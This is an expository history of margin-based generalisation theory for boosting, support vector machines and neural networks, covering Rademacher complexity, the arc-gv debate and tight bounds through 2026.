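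Schapire's *Explaining AdaBoost* (2013) compares three ways of reducing the exponential loss. The 1,000 training examples were random lists of 10,000 plus and minus ones, each labelled by the majority of three fixed coordinates, as in the example above. AdaBoost, with a base learner that always picked the best single coordinate, made no test errors after the third round. Ordinary gradient descent reduced the loss much faster, but its test error never fell much below 40%. A version of AdaBoost that picked coordinates at random did about as badly. All three methods can make the loss arbitrarily small, so a small loss can't be what made AdaBoost accurate. The margin bound is vacuous here, because its leading term is about 1.1 for a margin of 1/3 and the experiment's 20,000 base classifiers (each coordinate and its negative).

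Mason and colleagues provide more evidence that the scaled margins are the better guide. They designed a loss that depends on the scaled vote and levels off for badly misclassified examples, so that an algorithm can stop focusing on them. AdaBoost can't do this, because its exponential loss keeps growing as an example gets further onto the wrong side. On nine data sets, some with deliberately corrupted labels, the new algorithm generally beat AdaBoost, and its advantage grew with the noise. They also ran AdaBoost for 10,000 rounds on two data sets where it eventually overfitted. Their loss on the scaled margins reached its minimum at almost the same round as the test error, while the exponential loss gave no indication of when overfitting began.

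## 1999–2012: One calculation for both methods, and the turn away from neural networks

By 1998, support vector machines and boosting each had a margin theorem. The proof for support vector machines used the fat-shattering dimension, while the proof for boosting used small random committees. Within a few years, theorists had a measure of capacity that let them prove margin bounds for both methods in a few lines.

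### Matching coin flips

Take $n$ training inputs, throw away their labels and flip a coin to give each input a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, plus or minus one. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match these signs best. The Rademacher complexity of a set $F$ is the average quality of the best match:

$$\text{Rad}_n(F) = \text{average of}\;\max_{f\in F}\;\frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i f(x_i).$$

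Coin flips contain no pattern, so a set of functions that matches them well could fit almost anything. For classifiers that output plus or minus one, the complexity is 1 if the set can label the inputs in every possible way, and 0 if it contains only one classifier. If the set contains only "always $+1$" and "always $-1$", the better of the two agrees with about 54 of 100 coin flips on average, which gives a complexity of 0.08 on 100 inputs.

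Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, give two reasons to prefer a capacity measure that can be computed from the sample. VC dimension allows for the worst possible inputs, so it usually overstates capacity, and other measures require the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows.

To link the complexity to generalisation, we again use a second, imaginary sample. We pair each training example with an imaginary one and subtract their losses. Swapping the two flips the sign of the result but changes nothing on average, because both come from the same distribution. We can therefore give each pair a random sign. The largest gap between the two samples is then, on average, at most the best match with random signs on one sample plus the best match on the other, or twice the complexity.

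Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, built general bounds on this idea. To bring in the margin, take the margin loss from Sutherland's bound and rescale it to reach 0 at a raw margin of $\gamma$. Its slope is then $1/\gamma$, and the complexity of the losses is at most $1/\gamma$ times that of the functions. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, proved margin bounds of this type. In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the set satisfies, for every $\gamma>0$ at once,

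$$\text{error on new data} \le \left(\text{share of training examples with } yf(x)<\gamma\right) + \frac{4\,\text{Rad}_n(F)}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\log_2(4C/\gamma)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest output any function can give. The third term is the small price of choosing $\gamma$ after seeing the data.

### Why a vote is no richer than its members

Rademacher complexity greatly shortens the theory of boosting. How well a weighted vote matches the random signs is the weighted average of how well its members match them, so a vote can't match them better than its best member does. The set of all votes over $H$ therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as $H$, however many members a vote has. Koltchinskii, Panchenko and Lozano (2000), in *Some New Bounds on the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, obtained the 1998 boosting bound as a simple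 application of their general method.

The earlier vote that memorised its training labels is no counterexample, because its margins are so small that this bound is vacuous too.

A similar argument works for neural networks, one layer at a time. Suppose the weights into each unit have an l1 norm of at most $A$, and the unit's S-shaped curve passes through zero with slope at most $s$. Each further layer then multiplies the complexity by at most $2As$. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the complexity, so with five layers it grows roughly as the tenth power of $A$, compared with the thirtieth power in Bartlett's bound. Neural networks therefore fit the same theory as support vector machines and boosting, and they did not fall out of favour because they lacked a theorem.

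### The two norms, side by side

For linear functions, the match with the random signs is $w\cdot v/n$, where $v=\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_i$ is the random walk from the proof about fat-shattering dimension. If $\lVert w\rVert\le B$ and the inputs have length at most $R$, the length of that walk immediately gives

$$\text{Rad}_n \le \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $B=R=1$, a margin of 0.1 on every training example, and 95% confidence, the new margin bound falls below 100% at about 1,800 examples, compared with about five million for the fat-shattering version.

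Now limit the l1 norm of $w$ to $A$ instead, and let each of the $d$ features lie between $-1$ and 1. The best $w$ puts its entire budget on the coordinate where $v$ is largest in absolute value, so

$$\text{Rad}_n = \frac{A}{n}\times\text{average of}\;\max_j |v_j|.$$

Each coordinate of $v$ is a random walk along a line, and it typically ends no more than about $\sqrt n$ from its start. We need the one that gets furthest. Counting both directions, there are $2d$ candidates, $v_j$ and $-v_j$ for each $j$. For any $t>0$, the average of $e^{tv_j}$ is at most $e^{t^2n/2}$. Since $e^{t\max}$ is no larger than the sum of all $2d$ exponentials, its average is at most $2d\,e^{t^2n/2}$. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

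$$t\times\text{average maximum} \le \ln(2d) + \frac{t^2n}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ gives an average maximum of at most $\sqrt{2n\ln(2d)}$, and therefore

$$\text{Rad}_n \le A\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, because a random walk very rarely ends much farther than $\sqrt n$ from its start. If the weights can't be negative, as in a vote, $2d$ becomes $d$.

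Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, point out that this removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ from the margin theorem of Schapire and colleagues. However, the new bound has a larger constant, so its leading term is smaller only above roughly nine million examples.

### Dual norms

Kakade and colleagues derived both results from one rule. Every norm has a dual norm, which measures the largest output that a weight vector can produce from features of norm 1:

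$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert x\rVert\le1} w\cdot x.$$

The definition of the dual norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ implies that $w\cdot x$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_*\lVert x\rVert$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If we measure features by their largest absolute coordinate, the dual norm on the weights is the l1 norm. Freund and Schapire's comparison of margins uses these two pairs of norms.

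The general theorem concerns a penalty $F(w)$ that curves upwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $\sigma$ when we measure distances between weight vectors in the dual norm. If the features have norm at most $X$ and the weights satisfy $F(w)\le W^2$, then

$$\text{Rad}_n \le XW\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma n}}.$$

The proof follows a second function, the convex conjugate of $F$, along the random walk. The curvature of $F$ limits how much each step can raise the conjugate's average, much as each step of the earlier walk added at most $R^2$ to the average squared length. The l1 norm has flat stretches and so lacks the required curvature. Kakade and colleagues therefore replaced it with an entropy, which measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the features. This entropy is at most $\ln d$, which is the source of the logarithm.

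The same expression appears in the theory of online algorithms, which update the weights after each example, as the perceptron does. It bounds how far an online algorithm's average loss can exceed that of the best fixed weights. Kakade and colleagues found that the guarantees for the two settings differ only by a factor of two.

A simple case shows when each norm gives the better bound. There are a million features, each plus or minus one, and a classifier gives weight $1/k$ to each of $k$ features and zero to the rest. Its l1 norm is 1 for every $k$. Its Euclidean norm is $1/\sqrt k$, and every input has Euclidean length 1,000, so the squared product of the Euclidean norms is $10^6/k$. The corresponding number for the l1 bound is $2\ln(10^6)$, or about 28. The last two columns show how many examples are needed to bring the main term of the margin bound down to 0.1 when the margin is 0.5.

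| Features in the vote | Squared Euclidean product | l1 counterpart | Examples, Euclidean | Examples, l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 28 | 64 million | 180,000 |
| 36,000 | 28 | 28 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 28 | 6,400 | 180,000 |

As in the earlier examples, the l1 norm gives the tighter bound when few features matter, and the Euclidean norm does when many matter. This is partly because the l1 bound crudely replaces the entropy with its maximum. Kakade and colleagues also prove a version that keeps the actual entropy. For an equal vote over $k$ features, the entropy term is $\ln(d/k)$, which falls to zero when the vote includes all the features. That version has larger constants, and the Euclidean bound is still tighter in the last row.

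### Norms for matrices

Matrix norms came into margin theory with models that have more than one output. Cortes and Vapnik had trained ten separate classifiers, one for each digit. In 2001, Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer trained all the classes together. Their multi-class support vector machine has one weight vector per class, stored as the rows of a matrix $W$. The constraints require the correct class to outscore every other class by at least 1, with some slack allowed, and the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of $W$.

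For any one pair of classes, the calculation is the same as with two classes. The difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ is $w_a\cdot x - w_b\cdot x$. This is the dot product of $W$, written out as one long vector, with a vector that contains $x$ in the places for class $a$, $-x$ in the places for class $b$ and zeros elsewhere. That second vector is $\sqrt2$ times as long as $x$. The Frobenius norm of $W$ therefore replaces the Euclidean norm used with two classes, although comparing many classes at once makes the bound somewhat larger.

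Nathan Srebro, Jason Rennie and Tommi Jaakkola used a different matrix norm in 2004, for problems such as predicting how viewers will rate films. The usual approach is to describe each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers, and to predict a rating from the dot product of the two lists. The table of predictions is then $UV^\top$, where the rows of $U$ are the viewers' lists and the rows of $V$ are the films' lists. Keeping the lists short limits the number of parameters. Srebro and colleagues allowed lists of any length and limited the Frobenius norms of $U$ and $V$ instead.

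The trace norm of a table is the sum of its singular values. It equals the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\lVert U\rVert_F^2+\lVert V\rVert_F^2)$ over all ways of writing the table as $UV^\top$. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, it is 7. The trace norm is the l1 norm of the singular values, and its dual is the largest singular value, the spectral norm. In this theory, the spectral norm measures the random signs on the data side, not the weights. For a table of random signs with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the spectral norm is about 63, whereas the Frobenius norm is 1,000. A table with a small trace norm therefore matches random signs much less closely than the Frobenius norm would suggest.

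The trace norm also makes the problem convex. Limiting the length of the lists does not.

### What convexity added

A margin bound holds for any classifier in the set, whatever method produced it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one with small weights and wide margins, even if one exists.

With a convex method there is such an assurance. Let $\hat w$ be the weight vector with the lowest training loss among all those with norm at most $B$, and let $w^\circ$ be the one with the lowest average loss on new data. If training loss and true loss differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every vector in the set, then

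$$\text{true loss of }\hat w \;\le\; \text{training loss of }\hat w+\epsilon \;\le\; \text{training loss of }w^\circ+\epsilon \;\le\; \text{true loss of }w^\circ+2\epsilon.$$

Uniform convergence provides the outer steps. The middle step requires that the algorithm has found the lowest training loss. A support vector machine does this because every local minimum of its quadratic problem is a global minimum, and because the algorithm and the theorem use the same set of functions, defined by the cap on the norm.

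For a neural network the middle step fails. Training minimises a non-convex function, as Yann LeCun, developer of the LeNet digit networks, noted in a workshop abstract in DIMACS's *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*. As late as 2015, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* could still offer no proof that a network trained from a bad enough starting point would necessarily improve. Weight decay can keep a network's weights small, but nobody could prove that the network would then also reach wide margins. Without weight decay, there was no general reason to expect the weights to stay small.

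Convexity also had drawbacks. The slack that Cortes and Vapnik minimised in place of the number of training errors gives more influence to examples far on the wrong side of the boundary. Minimising a convex loss is also not enough by itself to ensure good generalisation, as Schapire's experiment with random lists showed for AdaBoost's exponential loss. And training a kernel machine is a convex problem only because the user fixes the features beforehand, which leaves one layer of adjustable weights. For this reason, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues call support vector machines a clever reincarnation of perceptrons in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*.

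### Two wagers at Bell Labs

Doubts about neural networks predate these theorems. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat treated networks as another flexible statistical method, which generally need a great deal of data, and judged the networks of the time largely inadequate for hard problems. In 1995 Leo Breiman, the inventor of bagging, wrote a note about refereeing papers for NIPS, then the main neural network conference. One question he considered important and largely unanswered, quoted in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" He also asked what their effective number of parameters was.

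Bartlett's 1996 theorem gave a conditional answer to Breiman's question, that neural networks needn't overfit if their weights are small and their margins wide. According to a 2008 blog post, *To theory or not to theory*, the note in which Breiman asked the question also called mathematical theory "not critical" to the development of machine learning and recommended far fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry.

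Also in 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets about the future of neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton describes in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel headed the Bell Labs group where LeCun and Vapnik worked. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight in a network affects the loss, layer by layer from the output back. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why large networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, though he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

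In Hinton's judgement, both men were wrong. Jackel had some grounds for hope, since Bartlett had supplied both conditions and bounds by 2000. But no one had shown that large trained networks met the conditions, and the bounds were far too loose to account for the networks' error rates. Vapnik's bet that neural networks would disappear failed more clearly. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that in 2003 a convolutional network, a type designed for images, set a record of 0.4% error on the standard benchmark of handwritten digits. An ensemble of networks also won that year's NIPS contest on selecting useful features.

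### Why researchers left

Vapnik more accurately predicted what his colleagues would do. Schmidhuber writes that support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in the decade around 2000. According to Hinton, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, although psychologists still used it for their models and companies used it to detect credit card fraud.

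Participants disagree about how much the theory contributed to the turn away from neural networks. LeCun blames the theory directly. In an interview with Mitchell for the podcast series *Machine Learning*, he recalls that networks performed very well but became a topic of mockery because people were "favoring methods where the theory was easier". He considers it a mistake to drop an engineering method that works because the available theory doesn't cover it. His account fits an anecdote in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), in which an interviewer remembers the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him, in about 2003, that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to be worth pursuing.

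Hinton and colleagues list "much fancier theory" as only one of several attractions of support vector machines, which also worked better, took less expertise and gave repeatable results. In the lecture, Hinton says that networks with several hidden layers, except convolutional ones, mostly failed to do anything impressive. He attributes this to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting weights.

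The digit results are consistent with both accounts, since Cortes and Vapnik's support vector machine had matched LeNet4. A researcher in 1998 choosing between two methods with equal error rates could reasonably prefer the one with a unique solution and a bound. That was a worse choice for tasks that needed features no one could design by hand, but the data and computers that would have shown this didn't yet exist. Hinton and LeCun are also recalling a dispute that their own side later won. LeCun stopped working on networks for about five years, partly because the break-up of AT&T separated his group from the engineers who sold its cheque readers.

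Researchers' preference for other methods over neural networks persisted out of habit as it became harder to defend. In 2007, NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning, a name that LeCun and others had adopted partly because "neural network" invited ridicule. They held it anyway, with outside funding, and hundreds of people came. LeCun recalls that a leading computer vision conference later rejected his group's paper on labelling every pixel of an image, although the network matched the best accuracy and ran about fifty times faster than its nearest rival. One reviewer wondered why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand. Shortly afterwards, in 2012, a convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and researchers began to return to neural networks.

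## 1998–2026: Whether margins explain boosting, and how tight the bounds became

### Wider margins, worse predictions

Leo Breiman built an algorithm that widens margins further than AdaBoost does, but it usually did worse than AdaBoost. It should have done better if wide margins make a vote accurate, as the 1998 margin theorem suggests.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, treated boosting as a game in which one player assigns importances to the training examples and the other picks a weighted vote of base classifiers. The payoff is the vote's average margin under those importances. A base classifier with weighted error $\varepsilon$ has an "edge" of $1-2\varepsilon$, which is its average margin. By the minimax theorem, the largest minimum margin that any vote can reach equals the best base classifier's edge under the importances that make that edge smallest. If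 every choice of importances leaves some base classifier with a weighted error of at most 30%, then some vote has a margin of at least 0.4 on every training example.

AdaBoost does not always find that vote. Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv, approaches it in the long run, provided that the base learner picks the classifier with the largest edge in each round. It differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weight,

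$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t} - \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t},$$

where $r_t$ is the edge of the new classifier and $\rho_t$ is the smallest margin of the vote so far. The first term is AdaBoost's weight. For an error of 30% it is 0.42, and if the smallest margin is already 0.2, arc-gv subtracts 0.20 and uses 0.22. A classifier whose edge only equals the smallest margin gets no weight at all.

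Breiman also had a theorem that seemed to favour arc-gv. If every training example has a margin of at least $\theta$ (and $\theta$ is not extremely small), then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le R\left(\ln(2n)+\ln\frac1R+1\right)+\frac1n\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}, \qquad R=\frac{32\ln(2|H|)}{n\,\theta^2}.$$

This bound shrinks like $\ln n/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows, while the 1998 bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which is slower. Anyone who took the 1998 bound as evidence that margins matter had at least as much reason to think that the smallest margin matters most.

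To test this, Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds on decision trees from CART, a tree-building method he had helped develop. He pruned every tree to the same number of leaves so that neither algorithm could gain from more complex base classifiers. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had higher margins across the whole training set, but its test error was higher in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

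Grove and Schuurmans, in *Boosting in the Limit*, had reached much the same result a year earlier by linear programming. Finding the weighted vote with the largest minimum margin is a linear programme: maximise $\theta$, subject to $y_i\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x_i)\ge\theta$ for every example, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Their "LPboosting" algorithms achieved better minimum margins than AdaBoost but more often than not generalised worse. Grove and Schuurmans concluded that no simple explanation based on the minimum margin could be complete, and that boosting's success remained mostly unexplained.

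### Were the trees really equal?

The first detailed reply to Breiman came seven years later, in Reyzin and Schapire's *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They repeated his experiment with 16-leaf trees on five data sets and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They ran 500 rounds because arc-gv's margins were not clearly larger than AdaBoost's after 100.

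| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
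| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held on all five datasets. The difference looks largest on ionosphere, but each test set there has only 36 examples, so it amounts to about one and a half mistakes per split. The digit results are more reliable because each test set has 5,000 images.

Reyzin and Schapire's explanation is in the last two columns. Trees with the same number of leaves can differ in depth, and arc-gv's were deeper. A deep tree applies many tests to some inputs, which makes it easier to single out a few training examples. The individual trees did overfit more under arc-gv, with the difference between their test and training error larger by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points on every data set. The 1998 bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as the margins, so larger margins gained by using more complex trees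 need not lower test error.

This reply fits some data sets better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees had almost the same depth and overfitted by almost the same amount, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

Depth also has little effect on the theorem's bound, since it enters only through $\ln|H|$. A tree with 16 leaves can have about 9.7 million shapes, so the choice of shape adds at most about 16 to $\ln|H|$. The digit images have 196 pixels with four grey levels, which allows 588 different tests, and choosing one for each of the tree's 15 branching points adds about 96. Ruling out deep trees would therefore change the bound only slightly. The depth argument is a plausible account of what happened, but it doesn't follow from the theorem's numbers.

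Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by boosting decision stumps, which are all equally simple. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five, and its test error was lower on four. When arc-gv could not use more complex trees, it seems to have raised the smallest margins by lowering the others. The 1998 bound uses the whole distribution of margins, so it gives no reason to expect lower test error from arc-gv here.

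The results with stumps remove a contradiction to the margin theory but give it little positive support. On the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's average margin was 0.36 and arc-gv's was 0.14, but their test errors were 1.10% and 1.12%. If margins were the main influence on accuracy, such a large difference in margin should have led to a larger difference in error.

To test the theory properly, Reyzin and Schapire proposed finding base classifiers of constant complexity for which arc-gv has higher margins overall than AdaBoost, then seeing which algorithm predicts better. But in every case they tried, AdaBoost had the higher average margin. Later experimenters used linear programming to improve the margin distribution of a finished ensemble while holding its complexity fixed, but this did not improve performance on test data.

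### From the smallest margin to the whole distribution

The experiments did not answer Breiman's theoretical objection. His bound used only the smallest margin, yet for large samples it was tighter than the bound that used the whole margin distribution. If the whole distribution matters, it should be possible to use it to prove a tighter bound than his.

In 2011, Wang and colleagues proved a bound based on the equilibrium margin, or "Emargin". Gao and Zhou made the idea easier to see in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010, revised before publication in 2013). They proved a bound based on the $k$-th smallest margin in the training set. It treats the $k-1$ examples with smaller margins as errors, which allows a larger $\theta$. Setting $k=1$ gives a bound much like Breiman's, and choosing the best $k$ gives one much like that of Wang and colleagues.

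Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples have a margin of 0.01 and the rest have margins above 0.5. A bound based on the smallest margin contains the factor $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$. Counting those ten examples as errors adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate and reduces the factor to $1/0.5^2 = 4$.

Gao and Zhou's main theorem uses the same quantities as the 1998 theorem. Write $L$ for the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. Leaving out constants and the confidence term, they proved that

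$$\text{error on new data} \lesssim L + \sqrt{L\cdot\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\,\theta^2}} + \frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\,\theta^2}.$$

The factor $L$ inside the square root is new. It arises because counts of rare events fluctuate less than counts of common ones. In a sample of 10,000, the observed share of an event is typically off by 0.5 percentage points if its probability is 50%, but by only 0.03 points if its probability is 0.1%. The 1998 proof used an inequality that allows for the larger fluctuation whatever the event's probability. Gao and Zhou replaced it with a Bernstein-type inequality, which adjusts to the sample variance, and kept the rest of the proof, including its random committees.

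When $L$ is zero, the square-root term is zero and the bound shrinks as fast as Breiman's, but when $L$ is large it resembles the 1998 bound. The table gives the three bounds with all their constants, for a million base classifiers, 99% confidence and margins above 0.5 on every training example.

| Training examples | Schapire and colleagues | Breiman | Gao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35% | 234% | 101% |
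| 100,000 | 12% | 32% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Breiman's bound becomes sharper than the oldest one only at about a million examples, far more than any of these experimenters had. His objection that a sharper theorem favoured the wrong algorithm was therefore correct in the large-sample limit but had little bearing on samples of a few hundred or a thousand. Gao and Zhou's theorem answers the objection for large samples too, because its bound uses the whole margin distribution and is still sharper than Breiman's. The theorem cannot show, however, that the margin distribution makes AdaBoost accurate.

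### Explanations without margins

Statisticians had meanwhile started from AdaBoost's loss function. In 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described AdaBoost as a stepwise way of fitting an additive logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities. Suppose an input has the label $+1$ with probability $p$. The average exponential loss at that input is $p\,e^{-F}+(1-p)\,e^{F}$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

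$$F(x)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best score is half the logarithm of the odds, which is 1.10 for $p=0.9$. On this view, AdaBoost estimates the log-odds by adding up base classifiers one at a time. The unscaled score $F$ then has a meaning that it loses when we divide by the sum of the voting weights to get a margin.

This account led to new boosting algorithms with other loss functions. Theorists also proved that several versions of boosting approach the best possible classifier as the data grows without limit. Gao and Zhou object that such results cannot explain why AdaBoost resists overfitting on small samples. The formula also gives an infinite score wherever the label is certain, so it provides no natural stopping point on data without noise. In 2008 David Mease and Abraham Wyner published experiments that cast doubt on parts of the statistical view.

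Wyner, Mease and two colleagues proposed a different mechanism in 2017. They compared AdaBoost with random forests, which average many decision trees grown on random variations of the data and do not minimise any overall loss. Both methods can fit the training set perfectly, including any mislabelled examples. A single tree that fits a mislabelled example may misclassify a sizeable region around it. If many trees each fit the example but draw the region differently, their average is wrong only very close to the example and smooth elsewhere, so perfect training accuracy does little harm.

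They recommended boosting large trees without early stopping, which is hard to reconcile with Reyzin and Schapire's warning about deep trees. AdaBoost's success with trees of more than 2,000 nodes on the letter data supports them. But they proposed the mechanism as a conjecture supported by examples, without a bound on the error. The mechanism may still be compatible with the margin account, since a point on which many different trees agree has a wide margin.

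### Lower bounds

For two decades theorists improved the upper bounds for voting classifiers without knowing how much further they could go. In 2019 Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues proved the first lower bounds in terms of margins, in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*. These nearly matched Gao and Zhou's upper bound. In 2020 they and others published a sharper version for voting classifiers and a similar pair of upper and lower bounds for support vector machines.

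The results for the two methods have the same form. Let

$$K=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\;\text{ for linear classifiers},\qquad K=\frac{\ln|H|}{\theta^2}\;\text{ for votes},$$

where the linear classifier has weights of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1. (For inputs of length up to $R$, $K$ becomes the familiar $R^2/\gamma^2$.) Again leaving out constants and the confidence term, the best upper bound in 2020 was

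$$L+\sqrt{L\cdot\frac{K\ln n}{n}}+\frac{K\ln n}{n}.$$

The lower bound concerns the worst case. For a wide range of sample sizes, margins and shares $\tau$, there is a distribution of data for which, with a fixed positive probability, some classifier has at most a share $\tau$ of its training margins below the threshold and yet has an error on new data of at least about

$$\tau+\sqrt{\tau\cdot\frac{K\ln(e/\tau)}{n}}+\frac{K\ln(n/K)}{n}.$$

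No theorem that uses only the margins, the sample size and $K$ can give a smaller error bound than this. Some of the logarithms that had seemed to come from clumsy proofs are therefore unavoidable. When $\tau$ is zero, the error can be of order $K\ln(n/K)/n$.

The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds was under the square root, where the upper bound had $\ln n$ and the lower bound had $\ln(e/L)$. With a million examples and $L=0.1$, the upper term is about twice the lower one. For large $L$, the older Rademacher bound for linear classifiers was already better than the newer upper bound and matched the lower bound, which suggested that the upper bound, rather than the lower, could be improved.

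### Closing the gap

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed it for linear classifiers in February 2025. Their theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every weight vector of length 1 and every margin $\gamma$ between $1/\sqrt n$ and 1:

$$\text{error on new data}\le L+c\left(\sqrt{L\cdot\frac{K\ln(e/L)+\ln(e/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{K\ln(en/K)+\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

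where $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. The bound is asymptotically tight, meaning that it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

Earlier proofs replace the classifier with a simpler one, much as Schapire and colleagues replaced a vote with a small committee. For a linear classifier, the proof randomly projects the weights and inputs into $k$ dimensions and rounds the weights to a grid. The projection changes dot products very little, and the grid has only about $e^{ck}$ points, few enough for a union bound to cover them all. But the replacement can make a wrong prediction on new data appear correct with a wide margin, or narrow the wide margin of a training example. The 2020 proof uses a $k$ large enough to make both errors very rare, which introduced the $\ln n$.

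Larsen and Schalburg noticed that the earlier proof ignored chance changes in margin in the opposite direction. If the replacement often changes margins on new data, it also often changes them on the training data, and most of the effect cancels when we subtract one from the other. They therefore had to bound only the difference, which they did using Rademacher complexity. A smaller $k$ of about $\ln(e/L)/\gamma^2$ is then enough.

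In November 2025, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* extended the argument to votes with a finite set of base classifiers. Its bound has the form above with $K=\ln|H|/\theta^2$, up to constants, and matches the lower bound except possibly when the number of examples is astronomically large compared with the number of base classifiers. The improvement is small, by the paper's own account, but it matters because no substantially better bound based on the same quantities is possible for these two classic models.

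A tight bound can still be of very little use for a particular data set. In the letter experiment that started the discussion, $\ln|H|$ is at least about 2,770 and there are 16,000 training examples. Even if we ignore that the task has 26 classes, the 2025 theorem applies only to margins $\theta$ above $\sqrt{e\ln|H|/n}$, which is 0.69, and the smallest margin after 1,000 trees was 0.55. At $\theta=0.7$ the last term alone is about 37% times the unknown constant, compared with a test error of 3.1%. The lower bound proves that *some* distribution produces errors of the order given by the theorem. Images of letters evidently come from a much easier distribution, and a theorem that explains their low error would have to use some property of the images or the trees that these bounds leave out.

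Margin bounds have a similar difficulty with the most widely used descendants of AdaBoost. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) accepts that Reyzin and Schapire's stump experiments support the margin theory, but argues that margins do not explain the performance of gradient boosting, the family that includes the programs XGBoost and LightGBM.

### The error rate of AdaBoost

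The finite bound does not cover base classifiers such as stumps with arbitrary real thresholds, of which there are infinitely many. For these, theorists use the VC dimension $d$ of the set of base classifiers. They also describe the base learner by its advantage over a coin flip: whatever importances it receives, it returns a classifier with an error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. (This $\gamma$ is half the guaranteed edge, not a distance from a boundary.)

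For years the best bound on AdaBoost's error was of order $d\ln(n/d)\ln n/(n\gamma^2)$. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, brought it to within a factor of $(\ln\ln(n\gamma^2/d))^2$ of a known lower bound. In July 2026 Mikael Møller Høgsgaard removed that factor too. According to *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, AdaBoost's worst-case error follows the rule

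$$\text{error on new data}=\Theta\left(\frac{d}{n\gamma^2}\ln\frac{n\gamma^2}{d}+\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

As before, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $\Theta$ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors. With $d=10$, $\gamma=0.1$ and 100,000 examples, the first term is 0.046 before multiplying by the constant, and the older expression is 23 times larger.

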